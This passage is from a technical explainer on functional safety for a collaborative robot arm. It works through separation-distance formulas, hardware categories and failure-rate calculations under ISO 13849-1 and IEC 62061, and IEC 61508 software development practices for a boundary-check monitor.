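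Suppose the computer processing the sensor data is sometimes busy, so the stop command leaves 0.2 seconds late. The person covers another 0.32 metres and the arm another 0.20, so the required distance grows by 0.52 metres to 1.72. If the designer has allowed only 1.20 metres, the person and the arm can collide while the arm is still moving at about 0.4 metres per second. If nobody has shown that 0.2 seconds is the longest possible delay, 1.72 metres is not enough either. A timer that stops the arm whenever a result is late can limit the delay to a known maximum.

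The multiplication in the table rests on assumptions. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) lists two: the robot holds its speed during the reaction time, and then brakes at a constant rate. A learned policy could violate the first by accelerating just as the person appears. If the arm accelerated at 2 metres per second squared for 0.1 seconds, it would start braking from 1.2 metres per second instead of 1.0, and the required distance would rise to 1.37 metres. The designer can avoid underestimating the distance by using the highest speed that a safety-rated limit permits, rather than the speed at detection.

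### Fixed fields and ISO 13855

The bin zone has a fixed field, for which ISO 13855 offers a simpler formula:

**S = (K × T) + DDS + Z**

K is the person's approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a moving hand or arm. T is the overall response time. DDS is the distance a body part can get past the device before triggering it, which corresponds to C, and Z is the total of further allowances, such as measurement uncertainty. The formula leaves out the arm's own movement because the designer measures S from the edge of the whole area in which the arm can be dangerous. With the same figures and both uncertainties in Z, the distance is 0.64 + 0.20 + 0.11, or 0.95 metres.

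The 0.20 metres for body parts suits a sensor that detects the whole person. With a scanner near the floor, someone whose legs have just reached the field may already be leaning over it with an outstretched arm. The 2010 edition required an allowance of at least 0.85 metres for that arrangement, which would bring the total to 1.60 metres.

The November 2024 edition brought the two approaches closer together by adding separation distances for moving hazards, whether or not a person's direction of approach is known. For an unknown direction, the formula adds a term, SM, for the distance the hazard moves. In the example, SM is 0.25 metres, the same as Sr and Ss combined, and the total is again 1.20 metres.

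SM also includes an allowance for acceleration, but in the version Pilz prints, this allowance covers only the extra distance travelled during the control system's response time. A designer therefore has to check separately that the braking figures start from the higher speed.

SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) adds that the new edition includes extra distances for a sensor's measurement tolerances. Pilz gives weakening brakes as another reason to add distance. The standard also replaces the term "intrusion distance" with "reaching distance". Where ISO 10218-2 specifies its own distance for a robot, that distance takes precedence.

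### Overtravel past the monitored limit

At the aisle, the monitor compares the arm's position with a fixed plane, so the calculation omits the terms for the person and includes only overtravel, the distance the arm covers after it reaches the monitored limit. At 1.0 metre per second, the arm travels 0.10 metres during the reaction and 0.15 while braking, and uncertainty in position adds 0.01, for a total of 0.26 metres. If the monitored limit is 1.2 metres from the arm's base, the aisle must begin at least 1.46 metres from the base. The same 0.2-second delay would add 0.20 metres to the overtravel.

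At a constant braking rate, braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The table changes only the arm's speed and keeps the example's braking rate, reaction time and allowances.

| Arm speed (m/s) | Overtravel (m) | Protective separation distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.81 | 2.23 |

A designer who needs the space beside the aisle could therefore add a strip in which a safety-rated function limits the arm to 0.5 metres per second. The arm would then need a setback of only 10 centimetres, if the strip is deep enough for it to slow to that speed before reaching the setback. Hartmann and colleagues list stopping-time limiting and stopping-distance limiting among the safety functions added in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1. These functions keep the robot's stopping time and stopping distance within limits the designer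 specifies. Part 2 now also requires the instruction handbook to state each safety function's response time.

### Published calculations and tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did much of the early work on moving boundaries. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) described a system in which laser scanners measured the position and velocity of people near a robot. The system calculated the safe distance from these values and the robot's reported motion, then commanded the robot to stop or restart. *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposed a way to score such systems on both safety and productivity. The method draws a region around the robot and one around each obstacle, and reports the severity of any overlap as a percentage of volume.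 *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) gave guidance on the formula in ISO/TS 15066 for setups in which an external observer system does the monitoring.

The required distance depends heavily on the inputs to the calculation. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, so the person's walking accounted for 0.85 metres of the distance. For the robot's speed, it used the highest that the researchers measured during unconstrained movement. That works for a robot that repeats a programmed path, but a learned policy may later move the robot faster than it moved during the measurement.

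*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a much smaller distance, 0.236 metres, for Universal Robots' UR10e arm. The figure leaves out C and the uncertainty in the person's position, and its reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers two of the robot's control cycles but no sensor delay. The inputs are also inconsistent. They assume that the arm stops from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds and 50 millimetres, but an arm braking at a constant rate would travel 250 millimetres in that time. To stop in 50 millimetres, it would have to brake at about 25 times the acceleration of gravity. Using 250 millimetres raises the distance to 0.436 metres, still without the missing terms.

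Two recent studies measured the effect on production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) deployed a learning-based robot with a stop zone made of spheres around its links. The system recalculated each sphere's radius every 0.1 seconds, enlarging it as the link sped up and shrinking it as the link slowed. Total production time was 11 per cent longer than with no safety interventions. This is a modest increase, but it doesn't show whether the stop zone meets a Performance Level. The reaction time should also include the 0.1 seconds between calculations, because the person and arm come 26 centimetres closer in that time at the speeds in the example.

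In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) recorded operators' positions over several shifts at two industrial companies and mapped how often each spot was occupied. From the map they derived a protective field that balances the robot's speed against the distance it needs. The field shrank by about 17 per cent and productivity rose by 9 per cent. But a map of past positions cannot rule out someone stepping into a rarely used corner. The researchers treat the result as advice for the risk assessment and do not let the system apply it to the robot controller by itself.

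### Can better measurement shrink the distance?

Manufacturers reasonably complain that worst-case margins force them to make robot cells large or robots slow. The margins cover a person who walks straight at the arm just when every part of the safety system is responding at its slowest, although most of the time nobody is walking toward the arm at all.

The simplest remedy is to adjust the arm's speed to the distance available. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for speed, so the measured distance sets the highest speed at which the robot may approach the person. With the example's figures, the arm could move at 1.0 metre per second when the person is 1.20 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second at 0.80 metres, and it would have to stand still at 0.47 metres. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental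 Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that slowing down helps most where people are only passing, since the robot may never have to stop. Lower latency and stronger brakes also help, as Clara Vu argued in The Robot Report, because they shorten the distance needed at every speed.

A system can also measure how the person is moving. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that use continuous measurements of the person's posture to let the robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away.

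Such a system cannot rely on the measured speed alone in the formula, because people change speed and direction. If the person in the example is standing still, Sh appears to be zero and the distance falls to 0.56 metres. But someone who sets off with an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared (an assumed value) covers 0.24 metres in 0.4 seconds, so the required distance is 0.80 metres, which is still a third less than 1.20 metres.

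The saving requires the speed measurement to meet the same PL d as the rest of the safety function, because the distance now depends on that measurement and an error can bring the arm too close. The constant of 1.6 metres per second avoids the risk of a sensor error because it needs no sensor.

That constant is a convention, and people can move faster. ISO bases it on practical experience and excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard. An employee who ran at the arm at 3 metres per second would cover 1.20 metres before the arm stopped, 0.56 metres more than the formula allows. If people have reason to hurry through the bin zone, the designer has to use the layout to slow them down or make the field larger.

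## What must the hardware show?

The distances calculated so far assume that the monitor works when someone steps into the bin zone. But a transistor can short-circuit and a relay contact can weld shut. ISO 13849-1 therefore sets requirements for four properties of the hardware:

- its architecture, meaning how many channels it has and whether anything tests them
- the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel
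- the diagnostic coverage of the tests
- the measures against common cause failure, in which one event disables both channels

A channel is a chain of parts that can carry out the safety function on its own.

### The five Categories

The standard sorts architectures into five Categories. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of university course notes, lists the highest PL each can reach under the standard's simplified method.

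| Category | Structure | Effect of one dangerous fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel, no tests | Disables the function | b |
| 1 | One channel built from well-tried components | Disables the function, but happens less often | c |
| 2 | One channel with test equipment | Disables the function until a test finds the fault | d |
| 3 | Two channels with tests | Leaves the function working, but may stay hidden until a second fault disables it | d |
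| 4 | Two channels with more thorough tests | Leaves the function working, even if hidden faults build up | e |

In Category 2, the test equipment needs its own way to stop the machine. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes a design in which the diagnostic circuit controls a second switch in series with the output. If the output sticks on, the second switch cuts the power, which turns a dangerous failure into a safe one.

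Two channels also need separate ways to stop the machine. If both rely on one circuit to decide whether to stop, a fault in that circuit defeats them both. *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes a solution with two switches in series, one for each channel, so that either channel can cut the power alone.

### Failure rates and diagnostic coverage

The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) is the reciprocal of the dangerous failure rate. A channel that fails dangerously once in a million hours has an MTTFD of 114 years. ISO 13849-1 rates 3 to 10 years as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. It caps the MTTFD a designer can claim for a channel at 100 years, or 2,500 in Category 4. ISO explains in a technical report published in March 2026 that the cap forces designers to use redundancy and testing at the higher levels, instead of relying on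 one very reliable part.

For parts that wear out, manufacturers state a B10D value, the number of cycles after which 10 per cent of the parts have failed dangerously. Dividing it by a tenth of the yearly number of cycles gives the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) in years. Lundteigen applies this to a contactor, a heavy-duty relay that cuts the power to a circular saw when someone opens its door. Its B10D is two million cycles, so its MTTFD is nearly 55,000 years if someone opens the door once a day, but 57 years if someone opens it every minute for 16 hours a day.

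These figures hold only until the contactor has completed its two million cycles, because it then starts to wear out faster. The busy saw reaches that limit in 5.7 years, so the owner has to replace the contactor by then, even though its MTTFD is ten times as long.

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the system's own tests detect. Coverage below 60 per cent counts as none, 60 to under 90 as low, 90 to under 99 as medium, and 99 or more as high. The average for a channel gives more weight to parts that fail more often. The saw's door switch has a coverage of 60 per cent and its contactor 75, and the average is 73.6 because the contactor fails ten times as often. Lundteigen calls this medium and accepts Category 2 for the PL d that the saw requires. But 73.6 per cent is low by the bands in Lundteigen's own notes, and Category 2 with low coverage reaches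 only PL c, so the saw needs better tests or a second channel.

### FMEDA and the safe failure fraction

Under IEC 61508, analysts address the same questions with a table called an FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis). They list every way each part can fail, then sort the failure rates by effect and by whether a test detects the failure. The two rows below cover one transistor that switches an output of the arm's safety controller. The rates are invented, are given in FIT (failures per billion hours), and assume that a test detects 99 per cent of the short circuits.

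| Part and failure mode | Effect | Safe | Dangerous, detected | Dangerous, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output transistor, short circuit | Output stays on and the arm keeps moving | 0 | 5.94 | 0.06 |
| Output transistor, open circuit | Output switches off and the arm stops | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The column totals describe the whole device. Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS Safety Data* lists failure rates of 661 FIT for safe failures, 654 FIT for dangerous detected failures and 6.4 FIT for dangerous undetected failures in one of the company's safety controllers. The controller's diagnostic coverage is therefore 654 out of 660.4, or 99.0 per cent.

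The same totals give the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. It is 99.5 per cent for the Rockwell controller and 99.4 per cent for the transistor. Designers combine it with the hardware fault tolerance (HFT), the number of faults a subsystem can have and still do its job. ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association, gives the highest SIL that IEC 62061 allows for each combination:

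| SFF | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | Not permitted | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to under 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to under 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

Without its test, the transistor would have an SFF of only 40 per cent, and the table would not allow it to be used as a single channel. Lundteigen also applies IEC 62061 to the saw, this time with a contactor whose SFF is 85 per cent. A single contactor reaches only SIL 1, so the saw needs two for SIL 2.

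A designer can raise the SFF without making the device safer. A circuit with 100 FIT of safe failures and 100 FIT of dangerous undetected ones has an SFF of 50 per cent. Adding parts with another 150 FIT of safe failures raises it to 71 per cent, but the circuit still fails dangerously just as often, and it now stops the arm without cause more often. ISO's technical report avoids this problem by leaving safe failures out of its calculations.

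*The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, published in ELE Times, describes Category 3 and HFT 1 as similar but not identical. Category 3 lets a designer count diagnostics towards tolerating a single fault, but HFT does not. The article's author works for Analog Devices and sat on the committee that revised ISO 10218.

### How a safety controller tests itself

No single test can find every fault in a controller. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508-2, has separate tables of techniques for processors, memory, clocks, inputs and outputs, sensors and actuators. Five techniques are common in safety controllers.

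A lockstep processor has two cores that run the same program on the same inputs. A comparator checks their outputs every clock cycle, and a mismatch triggers the safe state. One core often runs a few cycles behind the other, so a brief dip in the supply voltage affects them at different points in the program. Lockstep does not detect software mistakes, because both cores run the same faulty code and their outputs still match.

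Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each piece of data. A common version corrects one wrong bit and detects two. A single flipped bit could otherwise turn a stored boundary limit of 1,200 millimetres into 3,248.

A watchdog is a timer that the program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and switches off the outputs. The watchdog needs its own clock, since a fault that slowed a shared clock would slow the program and the timer equally.

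The controller checks its output transistors with test pulses, switching an output off for a fraction of a millisecond and measuring whether the voltage drops. If the voltage stays up, the transistor or the wire has a short circuit. The pulse is too short for a contactor to react, so the arm keeps running.

Contactor feedback detects welded contacts. An auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main contacts, cannot close while any of them is welded shut. The controller checks this auxiliary contact before it allows a restart. The *Application Guide TwinSAFE* from Beckhoff, an automation equipment maker, uses a diagnostic coverage of 99 per cent for a pair of contactors with tests and feedback.

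In a single channel, a test has to find the fault and stop the machine before someone next needs the safety function. Under ISO 13849-1, a Category 2 system should therefore normally run at least 100 tests per demand, unless the test runs at the moment of the demand and still stops the machine in time. Employees enter the bin zone about once every 48 minutes, so the test should run at least every 29 seconds. Lockstep and test pulses easily meet this rate, but contactor feedback can detect a weld only when the contactor is supposed to open. By then an employee is already in the zone, so designers usually put two contactors in series.

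### A two-channel example

Suppose the arm's safety controller has two identical channels that test each other. Each fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, and the tests detect 90 per cent of those failures. IEC 62061 has a formula for such a subsystem:

**PFH = (1 − β)² × [λ² × DC × T2 + λ² × (1 − DC) × T1] + β × λ**

Here λ is the dangerous failure rate of one channel, 10⁻⁶ per hour, and β is the share of failures that affect both channels at once, assumed to be 2 per cent. T2 is the time between tests, one hour. T1 is the time until someone replaces the controller or checks it completely. ISO notes that such complete checks are unusual in machinery, so T1 is the full 20 years, or 175,200 hours.

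The first part of the formula covers independent failures. If one channel has a fault that the tests cannot detect, the fault remains until the end of T1. A fault that occurs at a random time therefore lasts for half of T1 on average, and the other channel may fail during that time. Either channel can fail first, which doubles the result and cancels the half. The term with T2 works the same way for faults that the tests do detect. It is negligible with hourly tests but would add about 8 × 10⁻⁹ with yearly tests.

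Independent failures contribute 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and common causes contribute 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 3,100 years. The second channel reduces the failure rate by a factor of 27, but more than half of the remaining rate comes from common causes.

| Coverage | Common cause share | Independent failures | Common cause failures | Total PFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
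| 60% | 2% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 2% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 99% | 2% | 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Raising the common cause share to 10 per cent roughly triples the total and moves it from the PL e band to the PL d band. Better tests cannot compensate, because the last term of the formula does not include coverage.

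The common cause share is also the hardest input to measure, since events that disable both channels are rare, so ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist instead. The designer earns points for measures such as separating the cables, using different technologies in the two channels, and protecting them against overvoltage, interference and heat. A design that scores at least 65 of 100 points may use the 2 per cent figure that the standard's simplified method relies on. That figure is therefore an assumption about well-designed equipment rather than a measurement of the particular controller.

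The result also depends on the formula. Lundteigen uses a simplified one that counts only undetected failures, assuming that the machine stops whenever a test finds a fault. With the same inputs, it gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the result above. This simplification is justified only if the tests still work after an event that disables both channels. A power surge that destroys two output transistors may also destroy the circuits that test them, so the higher figure is safer to use. ISO, however, considers the IEC 62061 equations very conservative in some cases. Its own method would cap each channel of a Category 3 controller at 100 years instead of 114. Using that cap in the IEC formula gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

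The failure rates of 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ are both in the PL e band, although the simplified table stops at PL d for Category 3. ELE Times confirms that a Category 3 design with 90 per cent coverage can reach PL e failure rates.

### Adding up the whole function

The controller is only one link of the bin-zone function. The table adds the others, with assumed values for the scanner and the drives.

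| Link | PFH |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Safety controller, from the example above | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Motor shut-off and brakes, six joints at 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ each | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The limit for PL d is 10 × 10⁻⁷, and the function's total is about half of that. If the controller's common cause share were 10 per cent, the total would rise to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, still within the limit. Improving the controller would barely lower the total, because the controller contributes less than a tenth of it.

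The joints take up most of the budget because the specification requires all axes to stop. The designer counts all six because any joint that keeps moving could injure someone. A humanoid with 30 joints of the same quality would reach 15 × 10⁻⁷ from its joints alone, well over the limit. To lower the total, its designer could show that some joints cannot cause serious harm, or add one shared shut-off that cuts power to all the joints and is counted only once.

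### Can cheap sensors replace certified ones?

Certified sensors are expensive, and some robot companies would like to avoid them. In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues for combining different types of lower-cost sensors and validating the safety function as a whole. Sharif, a founder of 3Laws, which sells robot safety software, says this approach fits ISO 13849-1.

The standard does not require certified parts, so a designer may build the function from ordinary components. Redundancy also lets less reliable parts reach a higher performance level. Two sensors, each with an MTTFD of 25 years, have a combined PFH of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ if diagnostic coverage is 90 per cent and the common cause share is 2 per cent. Adding the controller and drives from the budget above would bring the PFH of the whole function to 7.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is still under the limit for PL d. Using different types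 of sensor also helps, because a camera and an ultrasonic sensor are less likely to fail from the same cause than two identical cameras.

But the designer has to prove each of these figures. Makers of cheap sensors often don't publish rates of dangerous failure, and a sensor without built-in tests may have diagnostic coverage well below 90 per cent. Comparing the sensors with each other can provide some of the missing coverage, but only if they observe the same space and the comparison can distinguish a fault from a normal difference between two measuring principles.

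The fraction of failures with a common cause needs the same scrutiny, because sensors of different types may still share a power supply, a mounting bracket and a computer. If one failure in five disabled both sensors, common causes alone would contribute 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the pair's total would exceed the PL d limit. Adding a third or fourth sensor on the same power supply would not fix this.

The array also needs a rule for when its sensors give conflicting signals. If any sensor can stop the arm, false alarms add up. Five sensors that each give a false alarm every 100 hours would stop the arm without cause about every 20 hours. If the arm stops only when most sensors detect a person, it can keep moving when only one has detected someone. Either way, the hardware and software that combine the signals become part of the safety function and need their own rating.

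The designer must also show that a working sensor detects people, including those in dark clothing. A laser scanner's certificate already covers much of this work. KEBA, which sells ready-made safety technology, says that developing and certifying a safety solution often takes several years and is not feasible for small and medium-sized robot suppliers. KEBA has a commercial interest in that view, just as Sharif has in his. The cheap array makes most sense for a company that builds thousands of identical robots and can spread the cost of the proof across them. For a single arm beside an aisle, buying a certified scanner is almost certainly cheaper.

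### Single-channel designs under the 2025 robot standard

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 no longer requires two channels if the PFH stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. According to ELE Times, this limit is based on the PFH that Category 3 designs traditionally achieve, which is lower than the committee thought a single-channel design could generally reach.

A single channel with tests can meet the limit if it has an MTTFD of 62 years and coverage of 90 per cent. The tests miss a tenth of the channel's dangerous failures, and these contribute 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Much of the remaining allowance covers cases in which the test equipment fails first and the next fault in the channel goes undetected.

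The limit can be stricter than the old rule. A Category 3 design with only 60 per cent coverage was acceptable before, but according to ELE Times it needs an MTTFD of at least 43 years to match the new figure. ELE Times takes its values from a table in ISO 13849-1. The IEC 62061 formula, with a common cause share of 2 per cent, gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the same design, which would miss the limit.

Designers can also reduce the calculated PFH through fault exclusion, an argument that a particular fault cannot realistically happen. DGUV's *SISTEMA Cookbook 4*, a guide to calculation software for ISO 13849-1, includes a single position switch with a fault exclusion and a PFH of zero. This is reasonable for a simple, oversized mechanical part, but a PFH of zero removes the part from the budget completely, so the calculation will not reveal the error if the argument is wrong. A draft revision of ISO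 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) sets conditions for excluding a fault.

In support of single-channel designs, the committee member argues that modern semiconductors can be far more reliable than older mechanical parts and can test themselves more thoroughly and more often. He also considers design mistakes a greater concern than random failures in complex technology. A second identical channel does not protect against such mistakes, because it contains them too. Dropping the second channel makes robots cheaper and makes room for new sensors, such as 3D cameras and novel encoders.

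In a single channel, one fault that the tests miss is enough to disable the function, however low the PFH. The calculation also depends on a coverage figure that comes largely from analysis. If the real coverage of the 62-year channel were 80 per cent instead of 90, its missed failures alone would contribute 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the PFH, leaving almost no allowance for failures of the test equipment. A second channel gives some protection against such an error, and one with a different design can also catch mistakes in the first. That protection is worth the extra hardware when the arm is beside an aisle and a learned policy may drive it towards the boundary several times a day.

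## What must the software show?

The PFH of 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the bin-zone function covers only hardware failures, such as a welded contact. A mistake in the safety controller's program can also let the arm into the aisle.

The boundary check stops the arm if n · c + r > d, where the left side is how far a sphere around the arm extends towards the aisle and d is the monitored limit. Suppose an earlier step divides zero by zero because someone left a sensor's scale factor blank. The processor stores the result as a special value, "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. The check therefore never stops the arm, wherever it is.

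This fault is systematic, so it has no failure rate of its own. How often the arm fails to stop depends on how often the blank scale factor and similar inputs occur, which nobody knows in advance. The presentation *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), from the certifier UL Solutions, therefore describes software assessment as qualitative.

### Systematic capability

IEC 61508 instead grades the rigour of development on a systematic capability (SC) scale from SC 1 to SC 4. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, while an SC applies to one element of it, such as a scanner's firmware. An element with SC 2 can be used in a SIL 2 function if the designer follows its safety manual. The arm's two functions need PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, so SC 2 is the target.

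According to the 61508 Association's guidance for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), if a controller runs functions with different SILs, all its software has to meet the highest SIL unless the developer can show that the parts are independent. The same applies to code with no safety purpose, such as a display menu. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the safety-related part small and separate.

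A developer can reuse existing software, such as an operating system, if the supplier developed it to IEC 61508 from the start or if field records show that it is "proven in use". Otherwise, the developer has to specify, review and test the finished software, and show that any functions the monitor does not need cannot interfere with the monitor.

### The V-model for the boundary check

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, arranges development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right side goes back up through tests. Each test checks the software against the requirements or design at the same level on the left.

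| Phase | Work on the boundary check | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Define when the software must stop the arm, how quickly, and how it handles invalid data | Numbered requirements and a review record |
| Architecture | Divide the software into modules that read positions, calculate spheres, compare them with planes and switch outputs | Architecture description and failure analysis |
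| Module design | Define each module's inputs, outputs, units and permitted ranges | Module specifications and test cases |
| Code | Write the modules to a coding standard | Source code under version control, with review and analysis reports |
| Module test | Give each module normal, borderline and invalid inputs | Test results and coverage report |
| Integration test | Run the modules together, then on the real controller | Test results, including timing |
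| Validation | Test the finished software against the safety requirements | Validation report |

A requirement for the check might read: "Within 10 milliseconds of a position update, the software shall request a stop if any sphere reaches a monitored limit, or if any position value is missing, out of range or not a number." The 10 milliseconds are the safety controller's share of the reaction time. Missing and invalid values are easy to forget, so the 61508 Association expects software and hardware specialists to go through the hardware failure analysis together and ask how the software will respond to each failure. The programmers who will write the code also review the requirements.

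The team plans the validation before it designs the software. The plan lists the input signals, the expected outputs, the pass criteria and the people responsible, for every operating mode and transition between modes. Programmers who write these criteria after finishing the code could easily test what the code does instead of what it should do.

Module tests concentrate on the values where behaviour changes. With the limit at 1.2 metres and a sphere radius of 0.2 metres, the tester would place the sphere's centre at 0.999, 1.000 and 1.001 metres. At 1.000 metres the sphere exactly reaches the limit, so the requirement calls for a stop. But the check uses "greater than" and lets the arm continue. The error makes no practical difference to the distance, but the test that finds it leads the programmer back to the comparison. This version fixes both the borderline case and the invalid number:

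```
if not (n · c + r < d):
    stop
```

The arm may now continue only if the program can confirm that the sphere is inside the limit.

Two modules can pass their own tests and still fail when combined. If one calculates the sphere's position in metres and the other stores the limit in millimetres, the check compares 1.25 with 1,200 and never stops the arm. Integration tests check for such mismatches.

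Each requirement has a number that reappears in the design, code and tests, so an assessor can trace it in either direction. Assessors examine a sample and concentrate on parts that often cause trouble, such as timing, interfaces and mathematical algorithms. The 61508 Association also tells them to look for requirements that the team has rewritten many times, because repeated rewriting can be a sign of a problem that nobody has understood. If the team later needs to change the code, it starts with an impact analysis to determine which phases it has to repeat.

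### What changes with the level

IEC 61508-3 lists techniques for each phase and marks them as recommended or highly recommended, depending on the SIL. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify its decision in writing. The table gives some of the entries in the second edition.

| Measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subset of the programming language | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
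| Static analysis | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests that execute every statement | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests that take every branch | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Minimum independence of the assessor | Another person | Another person or department | Another department or organisation |

A restricted subset of a language leaves out the features that most often lead to mistakes. For example, if a programmer stores a radius of 0.2 in a whole-number variable, C silently converts it to 0, which reduces the sphere to a point. MISRA C, a widely used set of rules, restricts such conversions. The 61508 Association expects a safer subset of C at every level. This is stricter than the table, but sensible because using a subset takes little effort.

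Static analysis examines the code without running it. It can find a variable that the program reads before assigning it a value, or a path that the program can never take.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. A single test with the sphere beyond the limit executes every statement of the boundary check, because it reaches the stop command. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the arm may continue. Those two tests would also fully cover the original, faulty check, but they would miss its fault because neither uses an invalid number. Coverage identifies untested code, but it is weak evidence that the tests were the right ones.

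Where the table gives a choice of assessor, a new or complex design needs the more independent one. A conventional joint-angle monitor at SIL 2 may need only an assessment by a competent colleague who did not work on it, even if a learned policy drives the arm. A monitor built around a new kind of 3D sensor would probably need an assessor from another department.

### Compilers and test tools

The controller runs machine code that a compiler produces from the source code the team reviewed. Some compilers have an option that speeds up arithmetic by assuming that "not a number" never occurs. With this option, the compiler may turn the corrected check back into "stop if n · c + r is greater than or equal to d", which again fails to stop the arm on an invalid number, even though the source code is correct.

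The second edition divides development tools into three classes by the harm they can do:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, have no influence on the executable code.
- T2 tools, such as static analysers and coverage counters, can miss a fault but cannot create one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, can put a fault into the executable code.

For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence, from a history of successful use or from tests of the tool, that it behaves as documented. The 61508 Association suggests testing a new compiler version by rebuilding an earlier release of the software with it, rerunning all the old tests and comparing the results. It also advises developers to switch optimisation off or keep it as low as possible, because optimisers tend to remove defensive code that appears to do nothing. Any change of optimisation level counts as a significant modification.

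EL-Sayed criticises these rules because the effort they require for T2 and T3 tools does not increase with the SIL. The scheme he describes for the third edition takes into account the tool's possible effect, the safety impact and the chance that someone will notice an error. A compiler at the second of four impact levels would need the second of four qualification levels if the developer had no means of detecting its errors. The first level would be enough if checks on data derived from the compiler's output would reveal them.

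### Application software and parameters

Three parties determine what the arm's safety controller does. The controller's manufacturer writes the embedded software, including the boundary check, and the user cannot change it. The integrator, the company that sets up the arm for its owner, writes the application software, for example to link the scanner's signal to the stop function. A technician enters parameters, such as the position of the plane.

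ISO 13849-1 sets separate requirements for embedded and application software. Integrators usually work in a limited-variability language, in which they connect tested function blocks on a screen. This leaves less room for error, so the standard requires a simpler V-model. The integrator can still connect the wrong signal, so the application still needs a specification, a review and tests. If the integrator writes the application in C or another full programming language, the requirements for embedded software apply.

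Parameters need protection of their own, because one wrong number can move the boundary without any change to the program. IEC expanded the requirements for setting them in the 2021 edition of IEC 62061. A typical procedure for the plane has five steps:

1. The technician logs in with a password that only authorised people have. The computer that runs the learned policy should have no such access.
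2. The software rejects values outside a permitted range, and combinations that do not fit together, such as a long gripper with a small sphere.
3. The controller stores the values and sends them back. The technician compares them with the approved drawing and confirms them.
4. The controller calculates a checksum, a short number derived from all the parameters, and the technician records it in the machine's file.
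5. The controller recalculates the checksum at every start and at intervals during operation, and stops the arm if the result has changed.

With a common 32-bit checksum, random corruption goes unnoticed about once in 4.3 billion cases. An inspector can also compare the checksum on the controller with the one in the file to see whether anyone has moved the plane since the last test.

A checksum can't detect a value that was wrong when it was entered. If the technician types 1,300 millimetres instead of 1,200, only the read-back or a physical test can reveal the mistake. The read-back can also miss an error if the same code converts the numbers in both directions. If that code wrongly multiplies by 1.1 when storing the value and divides by 1.1 when displaying it, the technician sees 1,200 while the controller uses 1,320. The display should therefore use separately written code, and the technician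 should still drive the arm towards the plane and measure where it stops.

### Bounded timing

The separation distances depend on the slowest possible response, so the software has to finish within a known time. The usual solution is a fixed cycle. Every 5 milliseconds, the controller reads its inputs, performs the same calculations and sets its outputs. The number of spheres and planes has an upper limit, so every loop has a maximum number of iterations.

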